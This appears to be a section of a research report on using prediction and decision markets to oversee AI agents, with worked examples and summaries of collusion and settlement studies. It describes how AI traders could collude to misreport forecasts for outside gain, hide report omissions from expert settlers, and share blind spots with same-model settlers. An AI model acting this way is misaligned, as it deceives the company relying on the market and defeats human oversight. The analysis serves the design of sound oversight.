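Hudson's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it concerns whether one forecaster could gain by changing its report while the others keep theirs the same. A forecaster with an outside stake in the decision may not gain. Suppose the true chances are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B, and each forecaster gains $10 if the company installs B. They all report 0.74 for A and 0.75 for B. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, a forecaster that reports A honestly earns about $1 from the others' error, but the company then installs A and the forecaster loses its $10. The lie is therefore stable in a single decision without anyone enforcing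 it.

If B's true chance is only 0.10, the forecasters have to report a chance below 0.10 for A. An honest forecaster would then earn $136, more than the $10.

Cooperation can also help a company that averages three or more forecasts, because one honest forecaster may not be enough to counter a liar. Hudson notes that if forecasters can form coalitions, the others can work together against the liar, get the best patch installed and profit from the lie.

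### When an agreement holds

Traders who meet repeatedly can keep an agreement that would fail in a single decision, because a trader that breaks it loses future profits. Write C for a trader's average pay per decision under the agreement, H for its pay if everyone is honest, and D for what it earns in the decision where it breaks the agreement by telling the truth. Suppose that everyone is honest forever after a breach. Let δ be the trader's patience, meaning how much a dollar from the next decision is worth today, including the risk that there is no next decision. Keeping the agreement pays if

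C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δH/(1 − δ)

which, when D is greater than H, gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − H)

The table shows how this applies to the examples, with patch A's true chance at 0.80 throughout. The figures for the subsidised market are based on five traders who share the profit equally. When B's true chance is 0.10, the markets open at 0.50. When B's true chance is 0.75, they open at the original 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B.

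| Scheme | B's true chance | C | H | D | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised market | 0.10 | $7.36 | $3.85 | $136 | 0.974 |
| Subsidised market | 0.75 | $14 | $0 | $1 | None |
| Zero-sum scoring, $10 stake each | 0.10 | $10 | $0 | $136 | 0.927 |
| Zero-sum scoring, $10 stake each | 0.75 | $10 | $0 | $1 | None |

In the first row, a trader that breaks the agreement gains an extra $129 immediately but loses $3.51 in every later decision, so it keeps the agreement only if it expects at least about 37 more decisions. In the second and fourth rows, telling the truth earns less than keeping the agreement even in a single decision, so the agreement holds even if the traders expect no later decisions. Collusion is therefore easiest when the patches are nearly equal and hardest when the wrong choice does the most damage.

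AI agents may trade every few minutes, so interest hardly matters, and δ is mostly the chance that the same traders meet again. If the company has a 5% chance of replacing them after each decision, δ is 0.95, which is high enough for the agreement in the third row but not for the one in the first. Meeting the condition means only that an agreement could last. The traders still have to reach it and notice when somebody breaks it.

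### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model might collude without exchanging messages or dealing with each other repeatedly. Suppose two copies know that patch B has only a 0.10 chance of success, and each gains $10 if the company installs it. A copy that treats the other's false report as fixed can earn $136 by exposing it. But a copy may expect the other to match its own report, since both have the same training. It then expects $10 if both lie and nothing if both are honest, so it lies.

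Collusion and shared errors can produce the same forecasts. Colluding copies know the true probability but report a different one, while mistaken copies believe the false price and would correct it if given better evidence. To distinguish them, the company could ask one copy the same question in a setting where nothing depends on the answer. A mistaken copy would give the same wrong number, but a colluding copy would have no reason to lie unless it suspected a test.

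There is little direct evidence that language models reason this way about their copies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of different language models in the same markets, reports that pairs of the same model do not collude more strongly by converging on each other's behaviour. It also cites earlier work in which language models preferred to form links with models like themselves.

### Trading programs that learn restraint

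*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes the closest experiment to a betting market. It simulates a financial market in which a few speculators know an asset's true value and trade on it repeatedly. The price responds to everyone's combined orders. If all the speculators trade heavily, the price moves close to the true value and their profits shrink, so they earn more if they all hold back.

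Each speculator was a Q-learning program, which keeps updating its estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate, and each tried to maximise only its own profit. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each market and measured profits on a scale from 0 for normal competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. When other traders did little random trading, the average score was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

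The programs had learned to punish aggressive trading. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round, both traded aggressively in the next round and lost money, then went back to trading with restraint. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the programs never learned to punish, and the measure fell to zero.

In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs still earned more than competitors would, but they didn't react to each other's deviations. When a bold strategy had bad luck early on, the program gave it a low estimate and rarely tried it again. All the programs therefore settled on timid trading, a result Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

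Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while according to the study itself there was no agreement or intent. The objection matters for the law, but a company that relies on the price gets less information from it whether or not the behavior counts as collusion.

The first kind of restraint doesn't carry over directly to a subsidised market. An automated market maker pays the group the most for a given action when that action's final price is right, so traders who stop early give up profit. Restraint would pay more on an ordinary exchange, where informed traders profit from other people's orders. The second kind could be a problem under randomized execution, because the programs learned to avoid bold trades from the sort of noise that its rare but very large payments create.

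These programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized. A company will never make that many decisions, though a developer could train traders for that long in simulation.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices, its own sales and profit, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The instructions asked for long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents couldn't send messages, and nobody told them the competitor was an AI system.

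Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would have charged 1.92. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The first stressed that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that lower prices sell more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, averaging 1.69 with the second and substantially more with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the researchers tested the first prompt again with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

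To find out why, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. Over 3,024 such reruns, this raised the next price by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. A plan to undercut the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The agents also tended to follow each other's last price up or down, which fits a pattern of rewards and punishments.

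An experiment by Fish and colleagues counts against relying on the patience formula. They instructed the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should make collusion harder. Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as without the instruction, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. The researchers suggest that mentioning the future at all may have led the model to reason about it more.

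Similar behaviour appears in other markets:

- In repeated auctions between two bidders who valued the item equally, Fish and colleagues found that bidders earned 11.5% of its value on average when the prompt noted that lower bids bring higher profits. When it noted that higher bids win more often, they earned 0.6%.
- *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used language models as both buyers and sellers. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other.
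- In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce, and divided the markets between them.

None of these agents were choosing an action by trading. A seller sees every price and profits immediately when both prices are high. A trader in a decision market would have to work out that a false price for one patch makes another patch's bets count, and it would see results only for the patch installed. The experiments show that language models can settle into competing less, and profit from it, without an agreement. We don't know whether they would discover the decision-market version, although it is simple enough for a current model to work out in advance.

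### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies in the same pricing game, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The first was a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. The second deducted from the agents' profits a penalty that grew the longer they overcharged. The third added another seller that chose random prices near the old competitive level. The table shows the results for the prompt that had led to the higher prices, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

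| Remedy | Average price on the scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

These figures are rough because they come from one model and only seven runs per condition. Garra also notes that an extra seller takes customers from the other two, so the last row combines the effects of ordinary competition and the break-up of collusion.

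The penalty would be hard to copy in a decision market. Garra could calculate the competitive price and fine the agents for exceeding it, but the company runs its market because it doesn't know the right price, so it can't measure an overcharge.

### An independent trader

An honest trader outside the group is a stronger defence when the lie is large. In the subsidised market where B has a 0.10 chance, an outsider needs about $150 to buy A back up from 0.10 to 0.80, and makes $136 on average. The traders who sold A down lose $117 in total. If they expect an outsider to do this every time, they will stop lying. The outsider then earns only its share of the honest profit, so the company may have to pay it a fixed fee to stay.

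When the two patches are close, the same correction earns the outsider only $1, so it won't make it. Zero-sum scoring also fails against some colluding groups. If the company acts on the highest forecast for each patch, one honest forecaster can defeat a group that understates A, but not a group that overstates B. Suppose four of five forecasters put B at 0.81. The honest one can't stop the company from installing B, but it can make the other four lose about 27 cents each if B's true chance is 0.75, and about $30 each if it is 0.10. A $10 stake would cover only the smaller loss.

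The outsider must also have no reason to join the colluding group. If it shares the group's stake outside the market, or expects to trade with the same traders on many more decisions, its money makes the collusion harder to break.

### Different models, rewards and short markets

If traders run on models from different developers, each has less reason to assume that the others will act exactly as it does. Their outside stakes can also differ, since a competitor gains nothing from a payment to patch B's developer. But the repeated-game condition still applies to any traders that value future profits. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion, and *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to it. The choice of model still mattered, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with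 buyers significantly more often than GPT-4.1 did. Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, and both agents still charged more than the competitive price.

A reward for exposing an agreement raises D, the gain from breaking it. In the zero-sum example with two close patches, telling the truth earned $1, and the forecasters needed no patience to keep up the lie. A $500 reward for the first forecaster to come forward would raise the required patience to 0.98. None of the experiments above tested such a reward, and it has two weaknesses. Traders who coordinate without messages leave no evidence except a wrong price, which could be an honest mistake. And if the company pays the reward itself, traders can stage an agreement, have one of them report it and share the money. The company can prevent that by taking the reward from the other members' earnings, but then copies that expect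 to act alike gain nothing by reporting each other.

Short markets reduce the value of future cooperation. If traders know which decision is the last, they have no reason to keep an agreement that costs them money there. Since they can expect it to fail in the last decision, they also have no reason to keep it in the one before, and so on back to the first. The company can get a similar effect by drawing new traders for each decision from a large pool and giving them no memory of earlier decisions. Hiding past prices worked against Dou and colleagues' programs when there was little random trading, but it did not address the timid trading that the programs learned in markets with more random trading.

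In a one-off market, traders can still gain from lies that don't depend on future markets, such as understating the price of A when B is almost as good. Replacing traders frequently also makes it harder for the company to learn which ones forecast well, which requires following them over many decisions.

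## Settling bets on harms that are hard to observe

Even if traders don't collude, a company has to establish what happened before it can pay them. This is easy for a server outage, which anyone can see. Many harms an AI system can cause are harder to see, and a market can check the system only on outcomes that somebody can later establish. The table compares three questions a company might put to a market.

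| Question | Who settles it | When | What an AI gains by deceiving the settler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the patch cause an outage? | Software records the outage, and an engineer traces its cause | Shortly after the 30 days | An agent with 248 success contracts collects $248 instead of nothing |
| Did the AI's report omit something important? | An expert compares the report with the AI's logs | Days or weeks later | The report passes, and traders who spotted the omission lose money |
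| Will the system do serious harm within ten years? | A regulator, a court or a panel | Up to ten years later, or never | The system stays in use, and bets on its safety pay out |

In each case, a trader earns the most by predicting what the settler will decide, which may not be the truth. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the expert finds an important omission, and its price is 30 cents. An agent knows that the report leaves out a data leak, but that the expert has only a 10% chance of noticing. With b = 100, the agent would on average lose about $370 by raising the price to 99 cents, but would earn about $12 by lowering it to 10 cents.

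As in Hubinger's market making, the price is a forecast of what a person will believe, in this case the expert whose verdict settles the bet. An AI system that gets better at hiding omissions therefore looks more honest in the market. The market's track record won't reveal the problem, because the company compares the prices with the same expert's verdicts.

### Bets that nobody can collect

After a catastrophe, the winners may not be alive to collect. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* works out how this affects the price. Write E for the event in the contract, and X for a disaster that prevents anyone from collecting. Traders care only about the cases without X, so the break-even price is

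P(E | not X) = P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X))

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of doing serious harm within ten years, and nobody can collect in half of those cases. A contract that pays $1 if the harm occurs is then worth 0.10 × 0.50/0.95, or about 5.3 cents, so its price reflects only about half of the risk. If nobody could collect after any serious harm, the contract would be worth nothing, however likely the harm.

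Demski raised the same problem in the 2017 post on futarchy and pointed out that nobody can correct the price to account for it if the disaster makes money worthless. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* adds that the market can't weed out bad forecasters. Traders who overestimate the risk gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens.

That post suggests betting on near misses instead, such as accidents in biotech laboratories or conventional wars between nuclear powers. These happen repeatedly and leave people alive to collect their winnings. For AI systems, a near miss might be overseers catching an agent copying itself to another server. But a system that hides its failures well would have few recorded near misses, so the market's prices would make it look safe.

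In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposed trading tickets for places in a well-stocked shelter, which would keep their value until shortly before a disaster. Each shelter has a matching holiday resort. Suppose both kinds of ticket are valid only if the United States and Russia have just broken off relations. The price of a resort ticket rises with the chance of a break, while the price of a shelter ticket rises with both that chance and the chance that a disaster follows. According to *Compare Refuge, Resort*, trading one kind of ticket for the other roughly cancels the effects of interest rates and general wealth. *Bets on an Extreme Future* objects that the tickets are relevant only if shelters help, people have time to reach them, and somebody still honours the tickets. A disaster caused by a hostile AI system might meet none of these conditions.

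Bettors can also reverse the order of payment, so that the optimist pays now and the pessimist pays back more later if everyone is still alive. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a real bet of this kind. A commenter objected that Colbourn, the pessimist, would have done better to borrow the €10,000 and repay about €15,000 four years later. Such a bet is a kind of loan, and a pessimist has no reason to accept worse terms than other lenders offer, so its terms depend on the cost of credit as well as on the risk.

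### Settling before the disaster

Demski proposes settling the bets before the disaster. A bet on fundamental physics would pay based on a peer-reviewed article in a trusted journal, rather than on a particle that the market can't observe. A bet on catastrophe could pay based on a trusted estimate of how many people a plague or an AI system would kill. In both cases, the market would predict the conclusion of a slower but more reliable process.

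In the discussion of the post, Demski suggested using models as that process. Anyone who claims that a policy risks extinction would have to supply a fairly short computer program that fits the data so far and shows the danger, and anyone who disagrees would have to supply another that fits the data but shows no danger. The payouts would depend on these models, though Demski had not worked out how. But many short programs can fit the same history and still make different predictions about something that has never happened, and AI traders could write many such programs.

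The alternative is to have a human panel settle the bets, but experts disagree about these risks even after long discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months and were rewarded for sharing their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster. The settlement would therefore depend heavily on who sat on the panel.

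Bets can also be settled against other forecasters' predictions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, paid people to predict other people's forecasts. On questions with known answers, they were as accurate as people whose pay depended on the real outcome. With this method, nobody has to wait ten years to settle a bet, but a forecaster has no reason to report a danger that the others will miss.

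### Letting AI systems settle the bets

People are slow to settle even ordinary questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an expert checked 100 questions that AI systems had settled. Each check took 13 minutes, even with AI assistance, and the expert found that four questions had been settled wrongly.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tests whether several models settle questions better than one. Three models answered 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled, using the same search results. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.

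| Method | Correct settlements |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate followed by a vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by only one percentage point, or 12 questions. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' errors had been independent, but the errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. Combining the models helped most on some of the more ambiguous topics. On politics, the weighted vote scored 79.4%, compared with 76.2% for the best single model. On elections, it scored 91.3%, below the best single model's 95.0%, because the other models sometimes outvoted the one that was right.

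Agreement between the models was more useful for deciding which questions to send to people. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. When they agreed with less confidence, they were right 75% of the time. When they split, the majority was right 58% of the time.

The version with a debate did worse than the version without one, but most of the difference arose before the models read each other's answers. The models changed only 88 answers during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. On questions where all three models agreed before the debate, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without a debate. These figures don't fit well with Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers.

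One of the errors is especially worrying for oversight. The contract was on whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts. All three models answered "no" because they treated the lack of reports as evidence that it hadn't happened. A settler that reasons this way would clear any AI system that left no trace of its mistakes.

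AI settlers can also do fairly well on disputed questions. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions whose first settlement somebody had challenged. The models matched the final ruling in 71% to 90% of cases. Holders of a digital token decide that ruling by vote, so a model can match it and still be wrong.

### When traders and settlers share a model

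If the traders and the settler run on the same model, they will miss the same harms. Suppose one copy writes a report, ten copies trade on it, and another copy settles the bets. If the model fails to classify a data leak as important, the leak isn't in the report, the traders bet that nothing is missing, and the settler rules in their favour. The traders make money and the market appears to have an excellent record. A different model that detected the leak would lose money on every such bet.

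The company can reduce the problem by adapting randomized execution. After trading ends, it picks 5% of the questions at random and has an expert settle them. It multiplies the payments on those bets by 20 and cancels the rest. At 13 minutes per question, the expert would need about 217 hours to settle 1,000 questions but only about 11 to settle 50. Traders have good reason to believe the company will do these checks, because checking a report harms nobody. However, prices still won't reflect omissions that the expert would miss.

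### Markets that settle themselves

Some markets need no outside settler. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose one that works as follows.

1. Agents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each make one forecast.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
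3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last k agents receive a flat fee. Every other agent that moved the forecast from q_old to q_new receives

b [r ln(q_new/q_old) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q_new)/(1 − q_old))]

This is the average payoff under the logarithmic market scoring rule, calculated as if the event had probability r. With b = 100, an agent that raises the forecast from 0.50 to 0.67 earns about $15 if the last forecast is 0.80 and loses about $6 if the last forecast is 0.50.

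If an agent and the later agents are honest, the last forecast will on average equal the agent's own belief. The agent may still be tempted to exaggerate, because this pushes later forecasts towards certainty, where agreement pays more. Enough evidence from the later agents counteracts the exaggeration. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, six later agents are enough if each has an independent test that is right two times in three.

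The proof assumes that all the agents had the same beliefs before seeing any evidence (a common prior). It also assumes that the agents' evidence is independent, given the true answer. Copies of one model might satisfy the first assumption, but if they read the same logs and make the same mistakes, they violate the second.

*Carroll Mechanisms*, a research agenda from January 2026, argues that traders might not be honest without a common prior. Suppose one group of traders puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, another at 12%, and neither learns from the other. A trader in the first group who thinks the last forecast is equally likely to come from either group does best by reporting 7%, which neither group believes. The agenda also notes that the mechanism assumes traders don't care about the result. If one agent can trade under several names, the last k forecasts may contain much less independent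 evidence than the mechanism needs.

Agents can also collude. Srinivasan and colleagues note that these payments are zero if everyone repeats the same number, because nobody improves on the previous forecast. But a group can agree on a number far from the opening price. If the market opens at 0.50 and everyone reports 0.01, the first agent earns about $64, which the group can share. An honest group whose evidence supports 0.80 earns at most about $19 before the flat fees, so this market can pay more for false certainty than for an honest estimate. The company could prevent this by using trusted agents for the last k forecasts, an option they mention, but it would then need trusted settlers again. Srinivasan and colleagues describe empirical tests as the most important next step.

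### Paying for evidence

The design in *Evidence Markets* pays traders for evidence as well as forecasts. The parameter b falls as good evidence accumulates, and a trader whose evidence lowers it from b_old to b_new without changing the forecast p earns on average

(b_old − b_new) × [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

If b falls from 100 to 90, this is about $6.93 at a forecast of 0.50 and $0.56 at 0.99. A trader who takes no position on the outcome can't lose money by submitting evidence. If that evidence contradicts a confident forecast, the trader can earn more by also changing the forecast.

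When nobody can observe the outcome, the market settles by lottery after it has collected K pieces of evidence. If a share θᵢ of the evidence supports answer i, the chance of settling on that answer is

e^(θᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ/τ)

The number τ controls how random the lottery is. Suppose 70 of 100 pieces of evidence support "no omission" and 30 support "omission". With τ = 1, the market settles on "no omission" 60% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, but a trader can then influence the result more by withholding evidence. The paper's bound implies that a trader with 10 of the 100 pieces can change its expected chance of either result by at most 5 percentage points with τ = 1 and at most 50 with τ = 0.1. The company can avoid acting on a random result by looking at the evidence count directly.

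Counting evidence suits the paper's main example, finding out which of several language models is best at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question. It suits an audit less well, because one log entry that proves a data leak should outweigh 99 that show nothing wrong.

A language model also has to decide which evidence to accept. A trader who thinks the model made a mistake can stake money on a challenge and submit a written argument, but the same model decides the challenge. If the model can't recognise a particular fault, the appeal may fail too. The paper acknowledges that the model is a central point of failure.

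*A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (Klett, 2026) proposes contracts that never settle, each on a broad scientific claim. Researchers run experiments that each have their own market, and commit in advance to invest their profits for or against the claim, depending on the result. The claim's price then reflects whether traders expect future experiments to support it. For oversight, the claim might be that an AI system hides faults, and the experiments might be attempts to catch it doing so. The price would be only as reliable as those experiments, so a system that could recognise and pass all of them would again look honest.

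### What the contract leaves out

Even a perfect settler can only apply the contract's wording, which may be ambiguous. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on which AI model would be "top-ranked" on 30 April 2026. The contract named no leaderboard, and rankings can disagree, so the result depended on which one Kalshi chose. Wen and colleagues describe a Polymarket contract, with over $200 million in trades, on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit. Traders disagreed about whether the dark jacket and trousers he wore to a NATO summit counted. Checking the wording in advance with a language model may not help much. When Wen and colleagues tested four models on predicting which contracts would lead to disputes, the best was right only 57% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50%.

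A clear measure can still be easy to manipulate. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, cites evidence consistent with traders moving the price of Bitcoin just before short-term bets on it settled. Similarly, an agent holding a contract that pays if the server is running at noon on day 30 can collect by restarting it at 11:59. Basing the payout on uptime over the whole month makes such manipulation harder.

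The larger problem is harm that the contract doesn't cover. Suppose patch A has a 0.80 chance of preventing outages for 30 days. Patch B has a 0.90 chance, but it also exposes customer records and fills the disk on day 31. A perfectly accurate market ranks patch B higher, and no trader can profit by mentioning either fault. The company can add a contract for each harm it thinks of, or subtract a penalty for each from a single measure of success. To cover the harms it hasn't thought of, it could use a contract that pays if reviewers decide after one year that installing the patch was a mistake. The price would reflect those harms only if traders expected the reviewers to notice them.
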